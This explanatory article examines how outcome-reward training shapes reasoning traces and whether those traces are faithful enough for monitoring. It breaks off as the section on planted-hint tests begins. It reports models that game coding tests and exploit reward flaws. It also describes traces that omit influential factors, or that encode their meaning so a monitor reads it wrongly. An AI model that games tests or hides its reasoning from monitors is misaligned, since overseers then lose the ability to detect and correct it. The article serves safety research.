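# How reasoning training shapes a model's chain of thought, and whether the visible reasoning shows what drives the answer

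## What a reasoning trace is, how it is trained, and what it would mean for it to be faithful

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. When asked for 17 times 24, a model might write "17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, together 408" and then give the answer, 408. On hard problems, a trace can run to tens of thousands of words.

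Users read the trace to decide whether to trust an answer, and the leading AI companies use automated systems to check it for misbehaviour. Both uses assume that the trace reflects what happened inside the model. But developers train reasoning models mostly by rewarding correct answers, and a model can answer correctly while giving an inaccurate account of how it got there. We therefore need to know why rewarding the answer shapes the trace, and how much the resulting trace still reveals about what happened inside the model.

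### How a model produces text, and why written steps help

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An output of 200 tokens takes 200 of these runs, called forward passes, and each token depends on all the earlier ones.

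Nearly all frontier models are transformers, in which every forward pass sends information up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier points in the text, but not what higher layers computed. If the top of the stack has multiplied 17 by 20 to get 340, and the rest of the calculation starts from 340, the model can get the number back to the bottom only by writing it down, so that the next pass takes it in as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describes the trace as working memory for this reason.

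*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in terms of search. In a search, each step, and the decision to stop, depends on the result of the previous step. A fixed stack of layers can carry out a fixed sequence of operations, but it has trouble with a search whose length grows with the difficulty of the problem. When the model writes out its steps, the number of layers no longer caps the length of the search. The paper cites a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that, under idealised conditions, a transformer that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

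This argument does not require that a person be able to read the notes. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could use tokens with meanings nobody else can decode, but they expect current models to use words roughly as people do because training on human text leaves a strong tendency to do so. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports the view of Levy and colleagues, who think of the trace as "externalized computational state" and not as a message to anyone. On that view, a trace is like the carried digits a child writes during long addition, which an onlooker can learn a good deal from even though the child did not write them for the onlooker.

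### From a prompt to a training method

In 2022, users prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces the "think step by step" prompt to a paper from that May, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Other researchers instead put a few worked examples in the prompt. Both methods improved performance on complex problems without changing the model.

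With o1, released in September 2024, OpenAI moved the technique into training. It used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, according to its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI gave few details of its method. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in much more detail, and its account shows what the usual stages of training do.

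The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The second is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate chosen examples, such as questions with worked solutions. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A rollout is one sampled trace together with its answer. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer.

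*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models. For the first, R1-Zero, the company skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit the model. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 outputs per question. Fixed rules gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between the prescribed tags, but they did not score the content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew steadily longer, the model began to revisit its own steps, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

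R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in more stages. It first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. Next, it sampled outputs from the resulting model, selected among them, and fine-tuned again on a mixture of reasoning and other material. A second round of reinforcement learning added scores from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety score covered the whole response, including the trace.

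R1 thus had two rewards that depended directly on the text of its trace. By contrast, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026), OpenAI restates a commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models.

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. A language model's next action is its next token, so the policy is the trained model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, in both the trace and the answer. An update that makes a well-rewarded rollout more likely therefore affects the trace too, even if the score came from the answer alone. AI companies also use "policy" in a separate sense, for their rules about usage and model behaviour.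 OpenAI was using this sense when it wrote of o1 that it could not "train any policy compliance" onto the chain of thought.

A trace is *policy-conditioned* (not an established term) if its content, style and omissions depend on what training reinforced. R1's traces are a mild example. DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping its traces in a single language, and found that this made them more readable but made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

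### Five properties that people run together

People judge reasoning traces with a few similar-sounding words that mean different things, and each requires a different kind of check.

| Property | Meaning | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A human reader finds the trace convincing | Asking readers |
| Faithful | The trace accurately represents what produced the answer | Comparing the trace with the model's computation, directly or by experiment |
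| Causally important | The answer depends on the trace | Changing or removing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes |
| Verifiable | An outside reader can work out the answer from the trace | Giving the trace to such a reader |
| Monitorable | A reader can detect the model's relevant behaviour from its trace, even an incomplete one | Counting what the reader catches and misses |

A model asked whether 91 is prime might write, "91 is 7 times 13, so it is not prime." This trace is plausible, and it is verifiable because anyone can check the arithmetic. But if the model gives the same answer just as often when researchers delete the trace, because the fact was common in its training text, then the trace is not causally important. It is an unfaithful account of how the answer arose, although it is true. A second model might write only "small ones no, next one yes, done" and start getting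 the question wrong when researchers delete that line. Its trace is causally important, but no reader could verify anything from it.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) defines this contrast precisely for a question q, trace t and answer y. If y is statistically independent of t once q is fixed, the trace made no difference to the answer. If y is independent of q once t is fixed, the trace contains everything needed to arrive at the answer. A good trace meets only the second condition. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses arrows to draw a related distinction: in faithful reasoning, information travels from prompt to trace to answer, while in unfaithful reasoning some of it goes directly from prompt to answer. Both routes can be in use at once, in which case the trace is partly responsible for the answer.

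### What faithfulness asks for

The standard reference for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which predates reasoning models and covers language-processing systems in general. The paper calls an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and plausible if it convinces people. It points to systems with a separate component that writes explanations and is trained on human ones. Such a component tends to produce convincing text, with no guarantee that the text has anything to do with the prediction. If a judge reads a prediction about reoffending and takes such an explanation for the model's actual reasoning, the combination of plausible and unfaithful may be the worst case.

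Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. A person who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations improve people's decisions does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the explanations that looked more sensible, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about which words the model had used.

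Researchers can look for contradictions instead. If a model treats two similar inputs alike but gives quite different explanations for them, something is wrong with the explanations. If an explanation identifies certain words as decisive, researchers can erase those words and see whether the output changes. One counterexample from such tests can disprove a general claim of faithfulness, but no manageable number of successes can prove it. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method of explanation to fail somewhere, because an explanation approximates a computation and so loses information. They asked the field to measure how faithful explanations are for a given model, task or range of inputs, rather than judge them simply faithful or unfaithful.

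*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the faithfulness of a chain of thought into four requirements. Causal relevance requires each step to affect the answer, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Causal dependence requires the conclusion to rest on the stated reasoning and not on some unstated factor. Completeness requires the trace to disclose every critical factor, and soundness requires it to follow accepted standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues relax the soundness requirement because a trace can faithfully represent bad reasoning, but they also call the four requirements jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with relaxing one. Nwadike and colleagues treat the quality of the reasoning as a separate property, validity, which seems cleaner.

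Most of the disagreement is about how complete a trace must be. No one expects it to list every internal computation. Barez and colleagues want it to work as a simplified causal model that identifies the important factors and relates them correctly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that researchers have been too quick to treat omissions as falsehoods. They criticize the popular test in which researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it. They argue that turning a computation spread across a whole network into a sequence of words is lossy compression, and that a trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful.

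The objection is right that all summaries lose detail, but it leaves open which omissions are harmless. If a model recommends a drug because of the patient's age and the trace discusses only the blood test, a doctor would not accept the omission as ordinary loss of detail. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, admit that nobody has yet specified which factors count as key. Their working assumption is that a factor is key if it has a measurable systematic effect on the answer.

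Experiments by Bürger and colleagues show that a trace can be causally important and still omit something that influenced the answer. They took difficult diagnosis problems and kept the cases in which the model gave the right answer less than 1% of the time without a trace. In these cases the model cannot have settled on the answer first and written a justification afterwards. Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and the traces almost never mentioned that influence. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need written steps for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while another factor affects the answer within a single forward pass and the trace doesn't show its influence.

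These distinctions matter in practice because many people rely on traces without testing them. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from April 2024 to June 2025 and used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify their claims. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the trace being a true account of a model's computation. This was the case for 14 of the 35 medical papers. GPT-4o's classifications will contain errors, and the medical sample is small, but relying on traces in this way is evidently common.

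### What a monitor needs

A trace can help someone catch a model cheating without being fully faithful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. A trace is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict some particular thing about the model's behaviour. Bürger and colleagues, following Guan and colleagues, sort those things into three kinds: what influenced an answer, what steps led to it, and whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. A trace can be good evidence for one of these and poor evidence for another. If a coding model writes "Let's hack" and then rigs the tests, a monitor can detect the cheating from the trace even if the trace leaves out other things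 that influenced the model.

The position paper by Korbak and colleagues argues for relying, within limits, on reasoning traces to detect misbehaviour. It gives two reasons why a trace may expose it. Some tasks take more serial steps than a transformer can perform without writing, so at least part of the reasoning has to pass through the trace (necessity). Models also often write out their reasoning when they don't need to (propensity). In practice, models have written openly about exploiting flaws in a reward or sabotaging a task, but Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of this is due to necessity and how much to propensity.

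The distinction matters because a propensity is a habit that further training could remove. Necessity is more durable, but it applies only to tasks that are hard for the model, and the set of such tasks shrinks as models come to do more within a forward pass. Even when a model must write out some of its reasoning, it may leave out the incriminating part. The paper therefore calls the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile and lists several developments that could end it, including much more outcome-based training, rewards applied to the trace, and new architectures that reason without words. It recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

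### Raw traces and displayed summaries

So far this section has discussed the raw trace, the tokens from which the model went on to compute its answer, but users of many products see something else. When OpenAI launched o1, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and keeping the trace useful for monitoring. OpenAI wrote that monitoring required the model to be free to express its thoughts "in unaltered form", and that it did not want to show users a chain of thought it had not aligned. Even this "unaltered" trace must have been affected by training, since the same announcement reports that OpenAI successfully taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them.

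Other companies made other choices. In 2025, users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could read its chain of thought, according to an Anthropic post that also warned against assuming such text is accurate. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with the hardware to run the model can read everything it writes. Displays change from one release to the next, and a quotation of a model's "reasoning" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it comes from the trace or from a summary.

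A summary of a reasoning trace is a separate text, written afterwards. It may be clearer than the trace, but it may also omit the one sentence that a monitor would have flagged. The summary cannot be causally important, because the model did not use it to compute the answer. Deleting it would leave the answer unchanged, but that result would show nothing about the trace.

Korbak and colleagues recommend neither publishing nor withholding the raw text of reasoning traces. Publishing traces would let users spot and report problems, but it would also tempt companies, for legal and reputational reasons, to train the traces to look safe, and that training could make them no longer worth reading. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, leans more against publication. Its January 2026 *Issue Brief* advised developers, other things being equal, not to train traces to "look nice", and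 for the same reason refrained from recommending public disclosure.

The argument has some merit, and it also suits companies that would rather not show competitors how their models work. Hiding traces means that outsiders can check less. Researchers who need raw traces work largely with models whose weights are public, as Yu and colleagues did with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and Bürger and colleagues with Qwen-3 and Gemma-4. For models with hidden traces, the evidence has to come from the companies or from evaluators they give access to.

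## The theoretical argument that outcome rewards shape the trace without making it a description

DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer traces as training went on, even though its rewards did not score the reasoning in them. The formula for the training update explains how a score on the answer changes the text before it, and why that text can change a great deal without becoming an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

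### The objective and its gradient

Let q stand for a question, t for the trace and y for the answer. The model is a policy π that draws a trace with probability π(t | q), read as "the probability of t given q", and then draws an answer with probability π(y | q, t). Both probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, written together as θ. The reward R(q, y) is 1 if y is a correct answer to q and 0 if it is not. Training tries to make the average reward, J, as large as possible:

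J(θ) = E[ R(q, y) ]

E is the average over the training questions and over the traces and answers the model samples for them. The trace is not an input to R, so it affects J only by influencing y, which the model samples after the trace.

To improve the model, the training program needs the gradient ∇J(θ), the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest. For a single question, J is the sum, over every possible trace and answer, of π(t | q) · π(y | q, t) · R(q, y). The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Together these two facts give

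∇J(θ) = E[ R(q, y) · ( ∇ log π(t | q) + ∇ log π(y | q, t) ) ]

The first term in the inner brackets is the change in weights that makes this trace more likely. The second is the change that makes this answer more likely after this trace. The reward multiplies both. The whole expression is an average, so the program can estimate it by sampling rollouts.

The term log π(t | q) is a sum with one entry per token, so every token of the trace gets the same multiplier as every token of the answer. If a trace has 3,000 tokens and its answer has 3, the same reward multiplies all 3,003 entries.

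In practice, developers usually score rollouts against one another. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, draws several rollouts for the same question and replaces each reward with an advantage. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the advantage of rollout i as

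Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. The update then raises the probability of rollouts that did better than their group and lowers the probability of the rest. (The full algorithm also limits the size of each update.)

No term in these formulas compares the trace with what the network computed. The network's internal activations affect the formulas only through the probabilities they produce. Korbak and colleagues liken the trace to those activations because outcome-based training supervises neither directly and shapes both through their contribution to a rewarded answer.

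### Four rollouts on a sorting task

Suppose a model has to send parcels to a left or a right bin. The prompt describes each parcel but does not give the rule, which is that even-numbered parcels go left. Parcel 48 has a red label, weighs 12 kilograms and is going abroad. The model produces four rollouts:

| Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red label, so left." | left | 1 | +1 |
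| "Heavy, so left." | left | 1 | +1 |
| "Even number, so right." | right | 0 | −1 |
| "Going abroad, so right." | right | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes every token in the two successful rollouts more likely, including the remarks about the label and the weight. It makes the words "even number" less likely because the model drew the wrong conclusion from them, even though they name the one property that matters.

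Even if the remark about the label had no effect on the model's answer of "left" in the first rollout, the advantage would still be +1, and the remark would still become more likely.

But a single group of four exaggerates the effect. At any point in a rollout, the model has some probability p of ending with a correct answer, and each new token can raise or lower p. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows that the credit a token receives, averaged over many rollouts, equals the change it makes to p. With large groups, the same holds for GRPO, up to a scaling factor that depends on how often the model solves the question. If the model has a 50% chance of success both before and after it writes "red label", the remark is rewarded in some rollouts and penalized in others, and its average credit is zero. R1-Zero's groups of 16 leave a good deal of noise in any one step, but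 much of it should cancel over thousands of steps.

So outcome rewards favour useful text over idle text, where a token counts as useful if it improves what the model writes next, whatever it means to a reader. At the stage shown in the table, writing "even number" tends to lead to "right", so the phrase loses credit. If the model later learns to follow it with "left", the phrase will gain credit. A remark that makes no difference gets zero credit on average, so the rewards don't train the model to drop it.

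### Equal rewards for different traces

The probability that the model gives answer y to question q, whatever it writes first, is

π(y | q) = Σₜ π(t | q) · π(y | q, t)

where Σₜ means a sum over all possible traces. The average reward depends on the policy only through this quantity. Two policies that give the same answers with the same probabilities therefore earn the same reward, however different their traces.

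Two models could both learn to sort every parcel correctly. One writes "48 is even, so left" and needs those words to answer. The other reads the number from the prompt, picks the left bin within a single forward pass, and writes a paragraph about labels. Both earn a reward of 1 every time. The second model is possible because the answer's probability, π(y | q, t), depends on the question q as well as the trace t, so the model can still read the question while it writes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* points out that the standard update can strengthen this direct route from prompt to answer along with the route through the trace.

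*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes a lazy version of the second model, which retrieves or guesses the answer and then makes up a plausible justification. This policy can be optimal when the reward depends only on the answer.

Training need not end there. A training run starts from a particular pretrained model and changes it in small steps, so which of the equally rewarded policies it reaches depends on that starting model and the steps taken. The run also tends to stop changing the model once the answers become reliable. When all the rollouts in a group are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the group has no effect on the weights, whatever its traces look like. Pang and Wang's training program discards such groups.

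### The vestigial reasoning hypothesis

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 blog post, builds on this and hypothesizes that much of the text in a trained model's trace is left over from training, like an organ that remains after losing its function. The text once correlated with reward, and nothing has since removed it.

The parcel example shows how this could happen. Early in training, the model can't reliably connect even numbers with the left bin inside one forward pass. When it writes "even, so left", its chance of success jumps from 50% to, say, 95%, and the phrase gains a lot of credit. But training on those same rollouts also makes the answer "left" more likely whenever the prompt contains an even number. The model gradually gets better at choosing the bin directly from the number, until its chance of success is 97% both before and after it writes the phrase. At that point the phrase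 no longer gains credit, but the model has learned to write it and continues to do so.

The post describes explicit and implicit reasoning as competing for reward until training converges, after which the mixture of the two stays fixed. How much of the reasoning remains explicit depends on how often the original model reasoned correctly in words and how hard each part of the task is to learn within a forward pass. A model trained on loan approvals behaved roughly as the hypothesis predicts, because it could still give most of its answers without its trace.

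A vestigial trace can be entirely true. In the parcel case, "even, so left" is the right rule, and the model uses the parity of the number, but it no longer uses the sentence. The post therefore recommends asking about any trace, "why did traces like this correlate with high reward during training?" and warns against assuming that the text helped the model on this occasion.

The sampling program draws each token at random, given the text so far, so if the model succeeds more often after one token than after another, the difference must come from the token's effect on what follows. The post's wording therefore needs some correction where it suggests that training reinforces text that merely correlated with success. By Pang and Wang's result, if text never affected success, its own rollouts add only noise to the training updates for that text. Text that has no effect now is more likely to remain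 from a time when it helped, or to have spread from problems where it does help, since the same weights produce the traces for all problems.

The post says that parts of it may turn out to be significantly wrong. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) partly supports the post's account. It tested a model every 50 training iterations and found that accuracy rose while the share of correct traces fell. A trace counted as correct only if it skipped no steps, so some of the decline may have come from the model leaving out steps it no longer needed to write. That fits the idea that the work moves inside the network. But the traces also got shorter after their length peaked, which one would not expect if unneeded text simply stayed.

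### Would a length penalty remove it?

A commenter on the post objected that developers could get rid of useless text by charging for length. The objective would become

E[ R(q, y) − λ · |t| ]

where |t| is the number of tokens in the trace and λ is a small price per token. At a price of 0.001, a forty-token aside costs 0.04 of reward each time the model writes it. Text that earned no credit now earns negative credit, and training should remove it. The commenter expected vestigial reasoning to mostly disappear in models trained this way, at least on problems like those in training, and noted that R1 had no such penalty.

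The post's author agreed that a penalty would probably work but had two reservations. Pressure to use fewer tokens might encourage a model to pack more meaning into each one, in ways a reader could not follow. And on a task as easy as loan approval, the penalty would favor an empty trace. A leftover trace gives at least some evidence of how the model used to approach the problem, even though it doesn't describe how the model approaches it now.

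A length penalty can also remove text that helps the model answer correctly. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares several ways of controlling length on mathematics and code, and finds that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. Beyond that length, extra text did not make a typical single attempt more accurate, although the model's most common answer across many attempts kept improving. If a developer sets the penalty too high, the model's reasoning will be shorter than the length at which accuracy peaks.

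The effect of a length penalty on faithfulness is uncertain. Korbak and colleagues worry that it could make a model skip important steps, but *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports an experiment in which a penalty raised faithfulness on a test with planted hints. Either way, the penalty measures only length, so two policies with equally good answers and equally short traces still earn the same reward. For example, "Red label, so left" is about as short as "even number, so left", though they give different reasons.

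### Why the trace may be informative all the same

Outcome rewards allow uninformative traces, but OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that training with them tends to produce informative ones. When a user asks an ordinary chat model to think step by step, the steps are part of its reply, and the model has learned to keep its replies helpful and harmless. In reasoning training nobody scores the trace, so the model isn't penalized for writing down an embarrassing reason. OpenAI compares the trace to a private space where a person can think anything without being punished.

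A misleading trace can even reduce the model's reward. A model that writes "red label, so left" and acts on it will lose the reward on every red-labelled parcel with an odd number, whereas "even number, so left" never fails. A successful model can keep writing a false reason only if it has learned to ignore it. Writing a false reason while acting on the real one is more complicated than writing down the real one, and it earns no extra reward when the trace is ungraded.

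OpenAI also argues that training in effect searches for the traces that are most useful for reaching a rewarded answer. Pang and Wang's account of credit supports this, and their experiments show it happening. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, to find inputs for which a given piece of code would produce a given output. The model could work backwards through the code or guess whole strings until one fitted. Rewarded only for its final answers, it learned to work backwards on 85% of problems like those it trained on. On three harder sets of problems, it worked backwards less than half the time and often guessed until it ran out of tokens. Pang and Wang then changed the model's method by changing the training problems, without scoring the trace itself. When they mixed in problems with only one solution, which make guessing less productive, the model worked backwards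 almost twice as often on the harder sets.

Wen and colleagues turn the idea into a theorem. They call a trace correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let α be the probability that a correct trace leads to a correct answer and β the probability that a flawed trace does. If α is greater than β, and the groups are large enough for stable averages, correct traces have a positive average advantage and flawed traces a negative one. For example, if 30% of traces are correct, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Correct traces then get an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.41) / 0.49, or about +1, and flawed traces get (0.2 − 0.41) / 0.49, or about −0.43. Training therefore shifts probability towards the correct traces.

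To check this, Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. They let each version attempt each problem up to 1,024 times and counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and a trace that another language model judged correct. The trained version solved more problems at every number of attempts.

The theorem is sound, but it requires α to be greater than β, which is true of some tasks and not others. In the parcel example, sensible reasoning about weights and destinations does no better than a coin toss. If a programming exercise has tests that a cheat can pass, a careful solution may pass them less often than the cheat does. A correct trace may also still not be faithful, as in the earlier example of a model that writes a valid factorisation of 91 when it already had the answer.

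Pretraining further supports the argument. A pretrained model has been trained on an enormous amount of text in which people give a reason and then act on it, so it starts with a strong tendency to do the same. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) explains why reinforcement learning does not easily remove this tendency. Gradients cannot flow backwards through the random sampling of a token, so training cannot gradually adjust the written words into whatever signal would best suit the next forward pass. It can only sample text that the model already has some chance of writing and reinforce the samples that did well, and most of that text derives from human language.

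In real systems, though, the trace is rarely free of all pressure. OpenAI lists ways reinforcement learning could make traces less informative: length limits, random drift from gradient noise, and a tendency to avoid lines of thought that sometimes end in low reward. Korbak and colleagues add that the same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may also make its traces more agreeable. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* similarly argues that a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the trace.

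### When the answer has to go through the trace

A policy can have a decorative trace only if the model can produce the answer without it. If a task needs more dependent steps in sequence than one forward pass can carry out, no such policy exists, because some intermediate results must pass through the written text. Korbak and colleagues rely on this necessity condition for hard tasks.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much a model can do without writing. They treat the network as a circuit of elementary operations, each with at most two inputs. Operations that do not depend on one another can run in parallel, so multiplying four pairs of numbers counts as one step. Adding the four results counts as two steps, because two pairs can be added at once and then their sums combined. The opaque serial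 depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that does not pass through anything a person could read. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the calculated depth at the longest text each accepts is at most 4,490 for the one-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Each step is a single addition or multiplication, so these figures do not mean that a model can take thousands of reasoning steps without writing them out. They are also upper limits, because no one has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit that does the same job. How the depth grows matters more than these totals. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps for the largest Gemma 3. If a model instead passed its internal state directly from one step of thought to the next, without choosing a word, the depth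 would be multiplied by the number of steps of thought.

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied a version of the measure to many models with public weights. They found that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The necessity condition has continued to hold fairly well as models have grown, but a change of architecture could quickly make it fail. Sheffield and colleagues single out designs that carry a large internal state forward from token to token.

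Opaque depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a language model that drafts many tokens at once and revises the draft over repeated passes. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque depth is 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the intermediate drafts, and 28.6 times if they cannot.

Even in an ordinary transformer, the condition applies only to results the model needs to carry forward. A quick influence, such as the effect of a patient's sex on a diagnosis in the experiments by Bürger and colleagues, can still reach the answer directly. The condition also doesn't guarantee that training will find a trace that carries the needed results.

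### A proof that outcome rewards can produce step-by-step reasoning

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that in one simple setting training does find such a trace, provided the training data include easy problems. In the task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of points in jumbled order (7 leads to 2, 5 leads to 9, and so on), then names a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It may write other points first, and the first end point it writes counts as its answer. The reward is 1 for the correct end point and 0 for the other.

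They first show that the trace is necessary because, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every version of the task in a single step. They then show that a small transformer can earn nearly full reward with different traces. It can follow the links one after another to the end, or wander back and forth along the correct chain for arbitrarily many steps before reaching the end.

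Even so, training leads to one of these. The proof considers a one-layer transformer that is initially slightly more likely to move forward along a link than backward. If a fixed share of the training problems start within a few steps of the end of the chain, training reaches a policy that moves forward at every step with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The training time needed grows only with the square of the chain's length, and the policy also works on harder problems than those in training. If every training problem starts far from the end, the model learns almost nothing, even when training time grows exponentially with the chain's length.

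The difference arises because the reward reinforces a step according to how much that step changes the chance of success. An unskilled model that starts far from the end will almost certainly jump to a wrong place along the way, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. A good first step therefore barely changes its chance of success, so the reward barely reinforces it. Near the end of a chain, a good step often decides the outcome. Once the model has learned from these cases, it can apply the same step further back.

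Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a standard language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on arithmetic problems in which each quantity depends on others. The model solved 52.9% of new problems at the highest complexity, 15, after training only on problems of that complexity, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of complexities from 1 to 15. It solved 91.6% when the mixture stopped at 10, though training on very simple problems alone was not enough. On a version with a single chain of dependencies, a language model labelled 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back and then calculating forward along it.

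This is the best theoretical evidence that outcome rewards can lead to a trace that records the method, because the trained one-layer model writes down each point it visits and has to read it to find the next. But the setting strongly favours this result, since one layer leaves little room for hidden work and the task offers no shortcut to the answer. The proof also fixes in advance the part of the network that connects each link to its two points, so the tokens keep their intended meaning from the start. In further experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained that part too, and the main results held.

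### Necessary text need not have its ordinary meaning

Whether a large language model needs its tokens is a separate question from what the tokens mean. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) ask the reader to imagine solving a problem in a room with a whiteboard, in *State over Tokens*. Every ten seconds you lose your memory, and in each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would need what is on the board, but you would leave out whatever you could redo in your head, and you might use abbreviations that no visitor could follow.

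They illustrate the second possibility with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), a sequence in which each number is calculated from all the earlier ones. A program could work out the sixth number by writing down each number and reading the earlier ones back to calculate the next. Another program could do the same but add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 from everything it reads. Its notes would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would still output 42. The second program depends on its notes as much as the first does, but a reader who interprets them literally will get every number wrong.

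The same trick works on any policy. A second policy can write the first one's traces in a code that replaces each token with a different one, and decode them as it reads. It gives the same answers and earns the same reward, even with a length penalty, because its traces have the same number of tokens. An outcome reward therefore doesn't favor plain language over code, even on tasks the model can't solve without a trace.

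Plain language has an advantage because of habits the model learned in pretraining. Reasoning training adds a different incentive, to write whatever helps solve the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think reasoning training has so far shaped traces less than pretraining has, but that this could change if developers greatly scale up reasoning training.

Opaque serial depth would not reflect such a change, because anyone who calculates it must first decide which parts of the computation are readable. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count tokens as readable after any amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the traces have become illegible in practice. This choice lets developers calculate the depth before training begins. It is also why Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting the depth alongside direct measurements of monitorability.

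## Planted-hint tests: whether models mention what changed their answer

Researchers can't work out from theory alone how much a particular model leaves out of its trace, so they test models directly. In the most common test, they add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. Because they planted it themselves, they know at least one thing that influenced the answer, even without access to the network's internals.

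### How the test works

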